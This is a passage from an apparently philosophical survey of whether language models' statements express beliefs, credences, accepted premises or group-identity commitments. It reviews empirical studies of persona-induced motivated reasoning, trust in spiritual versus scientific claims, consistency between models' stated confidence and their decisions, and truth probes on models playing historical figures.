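Schwitzgebel accepts that some people have the attitude Van Leeuwen describes, such as a person at a Passover meal who says that God spared the firstborn sons but readily agrees that it never happened. But he doubts that the attitude is typical, and his review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises three concerns. One is that many attitudes fall between this attitude and ordinary belief. A parent who thinks her daughter has a great eye for fashion may ignore some counterevidence and half choose to be convinced, though nothing about this is religious. Van Leeuwen allows for mixed attitudes, so they disagree about how common these are, and Schwitzgebel notes that the book has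 no systematic evidence on this.

He also suggests that many supposed religious credences are weak factual beliefs. One member of an evangelical movement said that a shock from his coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but he also repaired the coffeemaker. Someone who is 75% confident that a demon was responsible has good reason to check the wiring. Weak belief explains backup plans and doubts well, but it explains the Moroccan shopkeepers less well. Someone who is 75% confident that God is watching should be just as confident after the call to prayer as during it, so something else has to change, such as the shopkeepers' attention.

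The last concern is that religious credence may not be as separate from factual belief as imagining is. Nobody feels torn between believing that the Earth is old and imagining that it is young, but most people who say they believe it is young feel that they must reject the scientific account.

Van Leeuwen partly answers this by arguing that people can take a religious attitude even to the claim that something is a *fact*. A believer who insists that the Earth really is young may therefore still be expressing a religious credence, but her conduct, not her words, would have to show whether she is. Van Leeuwen describes a geologist who professes a young Earth in church but keeps it out of his scientific work, which fits the theory of two maps. A creationist who rejects geology wherever it comes up seems to have only one map.

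### Statements a model learns to make

To fit the theory, a model's statement should survive contrary evidence, have little effect on the model's other behavior, and exist alongside a more accurate representation of the world that the model still uses. It should also serve to mark the model as a member of a group. Resistance to evidence is not enough, since a habit from training or an instruction can also produce it.

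Models' statements about themselves are an obvious candidate for marking group identity. Developers often train models not to claim consciousness, and a model may deny that it is conscious in every conversation, whatever arguments a user gives. This looks a little like reciting a creed. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, examined how such training affects other answers. They compared three small open models with versions in which they had suppressed an internal effect of safety training.

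| Rating | With safety training in effect | With its effect suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own mind (0 to 10) | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| The minds of chatbots in general (0 to 10) | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| The minds of non-human animals (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 |

The denial therefore went with lower ratings of animal minds and slightly less belief in God. A religious credence should not govern other attitudes in this way, so by Van Leeuwen's fourth mark the denial looks more like a factual belief. The pattern could also come from a general habit of caution about minds and spirits. The models rated their own minds about the same as those of other chatbots both before and after the change, so there is no sign that they treated the denial as a special statement about themselves. However, these were questionnaire answers from small models, and suppressing an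 effect of safety training may change much else about how a model answers.

Fixed positions on contested subjects fit this view less well. A model trained not to say whether God exists will resist arguments from both sides, but its refusal does not signal allegiance to either, just as a civil servant's silence about politics at work does not. A model that always took one side would be a better candidate for marking group identity, especially if it ignored that position when solving practical problems. If it did not ignore the position, it may only have learned a firm opinion or a habit of stating one.

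### Partisan personas

A persona can belong to a group even if the underlying model does not. Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models political and demographic personas and tested how they judged evidence. In *motivated reasoning*, a person's wishes or loyalties influence what she concludes. One task, taken from research on people, used a table of results about gun control.

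A table of this kind might show that crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned carrying handguns in public, and in 105 of 130 cities that did not. A reader who hopes the ban works may stop at 220, because it is much larger than 105. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 81% of those without one, so the table is slight evidence against the ban's effectiveness. The reader's earlier opinion of gun control should not affect the answer, because the question is only about which conclusion the data in the table support.

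Models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the gun-control evidence correctly when the correct interpretation suited the persona's politics. Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed. This result is the closest match so far to the example of the loyal resident, who would find fault with a report of cracks in her own bridge but accept the same report about someone else's.

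The result still has two possible explanations. The persona may distort how the model reads the table, so that it never works out the right answer. Or the model may work out the right answer and then write what a loyal partisan would say, as an actor playing a biased juror must understand the evidence to misread it convincingly. The second case would involve two maps, but the partisan one would belong to an assigned role. To tell the cases apart, researchers could end the role-play and ask what the table showed, or look for the correct reading in the model's activations. The 90% figure was the largest effect, so a typical persona may be much less biased.

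### Whom models trust about spirits and germs

Models also treat spiritual claims differently from scientific ones, which might suggest that they have something like religious credences. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, studied this in six models from five developers, using two experiments with human results for comparison and a third with a new design.

The first experiment attributed impressive-sounding but meaningless statements either to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist's statements more credible (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale). In ten of twelve tests (six models, each answering as itself and as particular participants), the models favored the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age vocabulary with the language of physics, the leader's rating fell in all twelve tests. The experiment used only two statements of each kind,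 so the reversal may not hold for spiritual language in general.

In the second experiment, people rated how confident they would remain in a belief if a trusted expert who shared it called its mechanism "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models answered as those same people, confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for the scientific beliefs but changed by only −0.25 to +0.09 for the religious ones.

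The new experiment took place in a fictional village, where two men forecast the level of a river each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of other village events. A recurring fever, for example, might come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Guan measured how much more likely a model thought a claim was, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it:

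$$D = C_{\text{strong}} - C_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $C_{\text{strong}}$ and $C_{\text{weak}}$ are the model's ratings of a claim when the better and the worse forecaster, respectively, endorses it. Most models already gave the spiritual claims almost no chance of being true, which left little room for an endorsement to change their ratings. In a second version, Guan therefore told the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist.

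| Model | *D* for natural causes | *D* for spiritual causes | *D* for natural causes, as a resident | *D* for spiritual causes, as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

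In five models, a good record on the river raised ratings for hidden natural causes but hardly raised them for spirits. When the models answered as residents, this gap remained in four and disappeared in Qwen, whose original gap may just have reflected its very low starting ratings. In Llama, the record barely affected ratings for either kind of cause.

Guan concludes that models treat the spiritual as a separate domain, but this does not mean that they hold religious credences. Van Leeuwen distinguishes kinds of attitude, whereas domains differ in content. Someone with only ordinary degrees of belief could also have good reason to treat the spiritual separately, because a person's skill at predicting a river is some evidence that they know about goat pens but very little evidence that they know about ghosts.

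Another result supports this explanation. Sonnet's *D* for spiritual causes was 20.8 when the better forecaster told the residents that he got his forecasts from a river spirit, but 2.0 when he said he read a marked post in the water. The river spirit claim made his record seem relevant to spirits, so Sonnet gave that record weight. Only Sonnet clearly responded this way, and it answered each prompt only once, so the result needs repeating.

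The models also showed no sign of devotion. When they answered as themselves in the second experiment, they rated their confidence in the religious beliefs between 2.10 and 3.38 out of seven, and in the scientific ones between 5.48 and 6.07. Their tolerance of mystery appeared when they answered as other people. Guan suggests that they may have learned it from writing about religion, which often treats mystery as a good answer, or from post-training that teaches them to treat faith with respect. Such respect does not require religious credence, as when an atheist attends a church wedding. The experiments measured ratings without varying the stakes or the audience, so they could not show whether a model's religious statements mark group membership.

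### A speaker with no group to join

A resident might say that a bridge is safe partly because she wants to keep her friends. A model has no friends or standing in a group to lose. If group-identity commitments exist to secure a place in a group, it is hard to see how a model could have them.

A defender can reply that training plays the same part. The resident need not plan to impress anyone, since years of smiles and frowns from her neighbours may have shaped what she says. Raters may shape a model's statements similarly in post-training. If they reward a sentence because it is what "our kind of assistant" says, regardless of the evidence for it, the sentence persists for roughly the same reason a creed does. The reply has some force on theories that let training give a state its function, as selection did for the frog's fly detector.

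Seeking approval is different from signaling membership in a group. A statement marks membership because some people make it and others do not. A model rewarded for pleasing each user would tell residents that a bridge is safe and tell their opponents that it is dangerous, as a flatterer would. To produce something like a group member, training would have to reward the model for saying the same thing to hostile audiences too, and reward it because the statement distinguishes the speaker from outsiders.

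"As an AI, I have no feelings" may come closest to marking group identity, since it distinguishes the Assistant from the human characters that a model can also play. But the developer probably intends the sentence to keep users from being misled about what they are talking to, and a sentence can distinguish its speaker from others without expressing loyalty to a group. There is no sign that the model treats the sentence as a condition of belonging, for example by becoming more insistent when someone questions its loyalty than when someone questions the evidence.

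The objection is much weaker when applied to a persona. The loyal resident belongs to a group within the story, and a model can represent what that group expects of her and keep her statements close to those expectations. Whether the persona then has a commitment, or is only portrayed as having one, depends on whether personas can have attitudes of their own.

### What the group-identity reading predicts

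If a speaker says "The bridge is safe" to mark group membership, they should keep saying it after an engineers' report of cracks that would persuade them that any other bridge was unsafe. Someone who believes the bridge is safe may also resist a single report. If their credence is 99%, one report that is eight times as likely if the bridge is unsafe lowers it only to about 93%, but five such independent reports lower it to about 0.3%. A speaker who still calls the bridge safe after all five, without giving any reason to distrust the engineers, is not reporting a credence of this kind.

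Van Leeuwen's theory also predicts that hearing the founder of the residents' group say the bridge is unsafe should affect her more than an engineer's report. News that the founder stole from the group should weaken her attachment to the claim, even though the theft has no bearing on the bridge's safety. Researchers could give a model both kinds of news and compare the changes. They would have to test the model without a persona, because a model playing the resident may imitate disillusioned followers described in its training text.

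When a statement marks group identity, raising the stakes should make the speaker's actions differ from their words. For example, someone might keep saying that a bridge is safe but send the school bus another way. Small payments made partisans more accurate, but a model has no obvious use for money. Researchers could instead tell it that an engineer will check its answer before any bus crosses. If the model then mentions a crack that it had been dismissing, its earlier statement was closer to cheering for a group than to expressing a belief.

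A model should be less likely to repeat a statement that marks group identity when the setting changes, as with a premise it merely accepts for a task. The two readings differ when someone challenges the speaker's loyalty. The question "Are you with us or not?" gives a route planner no reason to change its assumptions, but it should bring a group-identity commitment back into use. Suppose a model with no assigned persona has routed traffic around the cracked bridge all morning, then asserts that the bridge is safe when a resident asks whose side it is on. Sycophancy could explain this answer if the model did not also give it to the bridge's opponents. If it did, while still routing traffic elsewhere, it would be behaving much like the resident.

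## Whether what models say predicts what they decide

An assistant that tells a driver a bridge is safe may also have to choose a route for an ambulance. A belief or credence about the bridge should guide the assistant's decisions wherever the bridge matters. A premise accepted for one task should guide them only during that task, and a commitment to a group may hardly guide them at all. Researchers have therefore compared what models say with what they choose, and their results seem to conflict.

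### One hidden number for each case

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns interpretationism into a statistical test. If a model acts as though it has a credence about a case, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that case.

Nine models read 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile (age, weight, diabetes and so on), and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads about a survey experiment and has to judge whether one group of participants scored higher on average than another.

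The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case. Three are reports of how likely the unknown fact is, one as a number and two on five-option scales. The other 13 are decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The probability *r* that the model states should scatter around *z*:

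$$r \sim \text{Beta}(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi)$$

This distribution has an average of *z*, and a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. With *z* at 0.3 and $\phi$ at 20, for instance, the stated numbers average 30% and typically miss by about 10 points. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability $P_j$ that the model takes the action depends on *z* as follows:

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

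Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher *z* always makes the action more likely. The two constants also determine a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not. Suppose the threshold for screening is one third and a patient's *z* is 0.5. If $\beta_j$ is 1, the model recommends screening 67% of the time. If $\beta_j$ is 5, it recommends screening 97% of the time, which is close to following a strict rule.

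These equations are deliberately simple, because a single number could encode any behavior if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough, and *z* would then have little in common with a credence. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither improved the predictions.

### Three versions of the same decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions come in sets of three differently worded versions that should have the same answer. In one set, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%. The second says that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

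Write *p* for the model's credence that the patient is ill. Not screening has an expected cost of 2*p*, and screening has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the model should screen when:

$$2p \geq 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \geq \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The bet has an expected gain of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is zero or more under exactly the same condition. At a credence of 0.4, the bet gains 0.2 points on average, so the model should accept it and also recommend screening under the other two prompts. At 0.3, the bet loses 0.1 points on average, so the model should do neither. A bet that wins *r* points for every point at risk matches a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). The other sets use *r* = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

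Many weaker models needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructed ones. Smolin and Wilder do not call the difference irrational, because someone who dislikes losing would also be reluctant to bet.

### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted the equations to some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model treated differently. Guessing scores 0.5.

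The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. As *z* rose, these models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a single point. Less capable models scored much lower, and their choices rose only weakly and noisily with *z*.

In a harder test, the researchers applied the equations to unfamiliar questions by fitting them to two of the three wordings and predicting the third, then doing the same with the three domains. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. For the best models, one stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. A driver who asks such a model for a probability therefore learns most of what she could learn from *z* about its choices, at least on tasks like these.

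*z* can predict a model's outputs well without corresponding to anything inside the model. Suppose one tendency leads a model to state high probabilities for old patients with diabetes, and a separate tendency leads it to recommend screening for them. The two outputs would be correlated across patients, and *z* would predict both, even though neither depended on a shared credence. A better test compares outputs about the same patient.

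### The model or the instance

Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind to find out whether the credence belongs to the weights or to a particular conversation. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about 30 cases in each domain without having to state a number. For each case, they sampled five reasoning texts and asked for a probability five separate times after each one, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

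About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning text it had generated. This would happen if the reasoning shifted the average answer by about 10 points and answers after the same text varied by another 10. If the weights alone fixed the credence, it should not have mattered which text the model generated.

In a second version, the researchers collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 reasoning texts per case. Probabilities given after the same text usually predicted the decisions better than those given after a different text. Since the patient was the same, this counts against the idea that the probabilities and decisions come from two unrelated habits that respond only to the patient. Probabilities from a different text still had some predictive value, so the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation, also contribute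 to the relationship.

The result does not quite show that the instance is the believer. The five answers after one reasoning text come from five separate runs that all begin with that text. This fits Chalmers's proposal that quasi-beliefs belong to the thread of a conversation, but it would also fit a model that simply treats its earlier conclusions as premises. If the reasoning ends with "this player is probably harmless", both the stated probability and the vote may follow from that sentence.

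### Bets, searches and abstentions

Other researchers have found large gaps between models' confidence and their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence in an outcome, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100. The models bet on the side their own confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

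In a warm-up, the market price implied a 25% or 75% chance that a fair coin would land heads, and every model except Gemma showed it could do the arithmetic by betting on the underpriced side each time. The bets were not random either, because each model's choices were highly consistent between two different betting goals.

The market's probability is also evidence that the models had not seen when they stated their confidence. This can explain small bets better than reversed ones. A model with a credence of 0.7 that sees a market probability of 0.5 might reasonably move to 0.6, but it should still bet on "yes".

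A confusion about betting could explain some of the reversals. Suppose the model's credence is 0.7 and the market probability is 0.9. A "yes" ticket costs $0.90 and is worth $0.70 to the model, while a "no" ticket costs $0.10 and is worth $0.30, so the model should bet on "no". A model told to bet in line with its beliefs might instead bet on "yes" because it considers that outcome more likely. The warm-up could not reveal this mistake because it used a fair coin, whose two sides are equally likely.

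Two further experiments produced smaller gaps. In one, Pal and colleagues asked trivia questions and let the models call a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In the other, they told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded which answers they kept. Models generally searched more, and abandoned their answers more often, when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the model searched.

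Higher stakes make the gap easier to see. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for an error. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if:

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. DeepSeek V3.2 had an average confidence of about 85% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. At 85% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 10, or −0.65, so abstaining, which scores 0, is much better. Yet the models answered almost everything, even when the penalty reached 100. At penalties of 10 or more, their choices on this exam matched what their stated confidence implied only 12% to 62% of the time, depending on the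 model.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as the credence reading predicts. Their decisions did not change either, although they should have.

Models do sometimes act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models' earlier confidence predicted which questions they would decline. The prompt encouraged caution, though, by warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

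The researchers also altered Gemma's activations. Shifting them in a direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the opposite way made it abstain more. This resembles the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief. However, the researchers found the direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with cases where the preference was slight. The shift may therefore have changed the preference for abstaining directly, rather than by changing the model's confidence.

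### What a stated probability leaves out

A comparison with the best possible bet depends on assumptions about the model's goals. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these assumptions by asking whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its goals, could hold the stated credence and make the same choices. For such an agent to be possible, the stated credence must pass two tests.

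One is *sufficiency*: the stated probability includes all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If sufficiency holds, about 15 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the others should be ill. If instead 22 of the diagnosed patients and 8 of the others are ill, the model's decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability.

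The other is *monotonicity*. As the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

The researchers applied both tests to four medical tasks, using GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations and let the models decline to diagnose. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Predicting the disease from the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% to 6% for the others. Choices were clearly monotone in nine combinations and clearly violated monotonicity in only one, Llama's decisions about feverish children.

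These failures don't rule out a credence behind the outputs. If a model states its credence with some random error, as Smolin and Wilder assume, its decision provides further, independent evidence of that credence. The stated number could therefore fail the sufficiency test even if the underlying credence passed it. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on their estimate of *z*, they found that the estimate missed little information for capable models. However, they based the estimate on all 16 outputs, including the decision being tested, which may have made the test easier to pass.

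### An agent in a maze

Each of these tasks calls for a single decision. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of decisions by gpt-oss-20b, which has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. At each step the model receives the whole maze as text, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down. Across 3,194 moves, the researchers used probes on the model's activations to estimate where it represented itself as being, and inferred from its moves the value it assigned to each position.

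They then calculated how much expected value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its estimated beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to being in a place where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 0.2 to being in a place where those values are reversed. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has an expected value of 0.2, so an agent that moves up loses 0.6, which is its *belief-action gap*.

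The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seemed to bring the model's moves closer to its beliefs. More precise beliefs don't explain the change, because the probes found the model's location less often after reasoning (13% of the time, down from 35%).

These numbers depend heavily on the inferred values. The value model predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in the inferred values.

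The model's own reports are easier to interpret. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. The researchers also asked the model about the maze at intermediate points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases was there also a change, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in any of its reports about the current state.

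Text from the model's reasoning had a stronger effect. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to that move in every test where it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of tests where that probability was at least 0.95. Such a model can have accurate information about the wall and still follow a sentence that doesn't reflect it.

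### Strength, task or method

Stronger models generally act more consistently, but strength explains only part of the difference. Smolin and Wilder's best results came from newer models than those Pal and colleagues tested, and Llama 4 Scout, the smallest model in Yamin and colleagues' study, had the largest gaps. But Pal and colleagues found that consistency correlated only moderately with task performance (0.51 on average) and more weakly with calibration (0.17). Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did worse than much smaller models.

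The same model's statements can predict its decisions better in one task than in another. GPT-4o usually bet on the wrong side, but when users challenged its answers, it and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent of the seven models. Abstaining may be especially hard for models because it goes against a trained tendency to answer, whereas a decision about a patient does not require a model to admit that it cannot answer.

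Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the researchers define consistency. Suppose a model accepts a 2:1 bet only when it would state a probability of at least 50%. If it states 40% and declines, Pal and colleagues would call this inconsistent, because the bet is favourable at 40%. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder would estimate the 50% threshold from the model's other bets and correctly predict the refusal. Smolin and Wilder measure whether an observer can learn how the model's choices follow from its credence, while Pal and colleagues ask whether those choices are right given the probability it states.

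Smolin and Wilder's strongest models also passed stricter tests, so the difference in method cannot fully explain their success. But none of these studies applied both methods to the same model and the same decisions. The evidence suggests only that capable models often act on something like a credence when a prompt describes one case and one choice, and do so less reliably when they have to decide whether to answer at all.

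### When outputs conflict

Two outputs can conflict without expressing conflicting attitudes. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% and declines a 2:1 bet on it gives up an expected gain of 0.8 points per point staked. Each answer involves random sampling, so researchers should ask both questions again before concluding that the model has two opinions. Yamin and colleagues made a similar check when they told models that their stated probabilities would be scored for accuracy. They compared the resulting change in those probabilities with the variation between repeated answers to the original prompt. The two were about the same size for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but Llama's probabilities changed much more with the new wording than between repeated answers.

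If a conflict persists when the questions are repeated, the next step is to compare how the model ranks several cases. Suppose a model states 40%, 60% and 80% for three bridges being safe, and accepts a 2:1 bet only on the last. Its threshold for betting is oddly high, but its bets and probabilities put the bridges in the same order, so a single credence for each bridge can explain both. If it instead accepts the bet on the first bridge and declines it on the last, its choices don't fit any rule that makes betting more likely as credence rises, and its stated probabilities and bets probably depend on different states.

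A conflict could also be a real division within one agent. Philosophers use the term *epistemic akrasia* for believing something while believing that one's evidence does not justify it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that reads a program's code and correctly concludes that the program has a security flaw. A reliable reviewer then warns, wrongly in this case, that such investigations are usually defective. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

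Agolli argues that an agent need not give up a conclusion whenever its self-assessment warns against it, because the process that keeps conclusions may use information that the self-assessment lacks. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have all received such warnings, of which 100 rest on good reasoning and 900 on bad. An internal signal marks 95 of the good ones and 45 of the bad ones. If the agent gains one point for each good conclusion it keeps and loses one for each bad one, it scores 50 by keeping only the marked conclusions. It would score 0 by giving them all up and −800 by keeping them all.

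The self-assessment in this example uses a different clue and is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But the agent keeps 101 conclusions that its self-assessment marks as bad, and 57 of those are good. Forcing the agent to follow its self-assessment would therefore discard more good conclusions than bad ones.

An agent like this might tell a driver that its reasoning about the bridge is probably flawed and still route an ambulance across it. A tester would record a gap between statement and action, although both came from useful states. Agolli admits that no study has shown this arrangement in a current system. The closest evidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model's stated confidence and the confidence they calculated from its token probabilities each helped to predict when it would abstain. A model may therefore have more than one signal of its own reliability,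 and these signals may not always agree.

None of these gaps is good evidence for the acceptance reading. People accept different premises in different settings for practical reasons, but Pal and colleagues gave their models no practical reason to rely on one premise when forecasting and another when betting.

### Consistency within one setting

Consistent choices can also fit the acceptance reading. Suppose a researcher adds "Assume that this patient's kidney test was abnormal" to all 16 prompts, although no such test took place. The model might then state 80% instead of 20%, recommend screening at every threshold and accept every bet. A *z* of 0.8 would predict these responses very well, but it would do so equally well if the model had read a real test result. The analysis therefore cannot distinguish a credence based on evidence from one that depends on an assumption.

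The original prompts already contain some assumptions. The prompt for one Werewolf decision tells the model to imagine that this is the final vote of the game. In the medical domain, the model has no information beyond the profile and treats it as accurate throughout, so its answers show what it concludes if the profile is true.

A model whose statements match its decisions may also be expressing something other than its estimate of the truth. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports that models' stated confidence tracks how committed they are to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Such a commitment, whatever produced it, could make a model's statements and decisions agree.

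The experiments provide even less evidence about group identity. Few groups expect their members to hold a particular view about an anonymous patient's kidneys. Even a partisan who says out of loyalty that her side's bridge is safe might accept an imaginary bet on it, because accepting is another way to express that loyalty.

Researchers could check whether *z* rests on an assumption by estimating it again when a doctor asks sincerely about the patient. A return to 0.2 would show that the model had accepted the abnormal test result without believing it. A *z* of 0.8 could mean that the model now believed the result, or that it was still answering as if the exercise were going on.

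## Whether the statements follow evidence or the assigned role

When a model stops saying that a bridge is safe, it may have changed its estimate of the bridge's safety or only what it says. Its next decision may not show which, because a model can act on what it has said even if its estimate hasn't changed. Researchers can learn more by changing the model's role, its training or the user's reaction, and checking whether the model's activations and later reasoning change along with its words.

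### Historical figures with outdated beliefs

Charles Darwin would probably have agreed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. A model playing Darwin may say so too, although physicists abandoned the idea long ago. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a role changes what a model internally represents as true.

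They used 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false claims that the figure would have endorsed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Since all of these claims are false today, a difference in how a model treats the two sets cannot come from their truth. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, and induced each persona in four ways:

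| Method | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Told the model who it was, how it spoke and what it could not know |
| Examples in context | Put up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life into the conversation, without naming the figure |
| Persona fine-tuning | Trained the model further on 300 answers written in character |
| Character training | Wrote a short constitution for the figure, trained the model to prefer answers that followed it, then trained it on self-descriptions in character |

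Llama mostly adopted the assigned roles. When the researchers asked for its name, birthplace, occupation and other details, it answered in character every time under a system prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, and only about half the time with examples in context.

Sturgeon and colleagues then applied truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. Fine-tuning can change the direction that separates true from false, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. To compare models, they rescaled a probe's raw output *x*:

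$$s = \frac{x - F}{T - F}$$

Here *F* and *T* are the probe's average outputs for known false and known true statements, so a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1.

Persona fine-tuning raised the score of claims the figure would endorse by only 0.05, to 0.43, while claims accepted in the figure's time and still true scored 0.86. Llama could therefore speak fluently as Darwin while its activations still separated his mistakes from the facts.

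A score of 0.43 is high for a falsehood, but these claims already scored about 0.38 before the persona fine-tuning, so the training hardly changed whatever the probe measures. Many of the claims are superseded theories that old books present as true. They might score this high if the probe partly measures how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it coheres with other statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

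### Partial protection for the persona's mistakes

The roles did leave some trace in the activations. Taking on a persona generally lowered the probe's raw scores, even for true statements, but the false claims that the figure would endorse fell less than those the figure would reject. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a *protection gap*:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{endorsed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

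For example, if the endorsed claims fall by 1.0 and the rejected ones by 1.9, the gap is +0.9. On Llama, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for system prompts, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for examples in context. It was positive for every persona under every method, except one persona under character training.

These figures are in the probe's raw units, and the gaps are much smaller on the scale from 0 to 1. With the original model's probe, the gap for character training on Llama is only 0.04 on that scale. Part of the effect may also have little to do with the particular persona. In a control experiment on Llama, facts from the life of the right historical figure produced a gap of 0.88, but facts about other historical figures produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts on subjects such as Antarctica produced one of about 0.35. On Qwen, only facts about the right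 figure produced a positive gap.

A different probe, using a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction, was 95% accurate at telling claims a figure would endorse from claims the figure would reject. This resembles the pattern that would show a delivery planner accepting a premise without believing it, with one state for what the role requires and another for what is true. The match is incomplete because the probe may respond to how old a theory sounds rather than to Darwin's opinion of it. To find out whether the model uses this state to speak as Darwin, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether the answers the model gives as Darwin change.

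### Standing by a claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own words and tested how the model behaved afterward. In one test, they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

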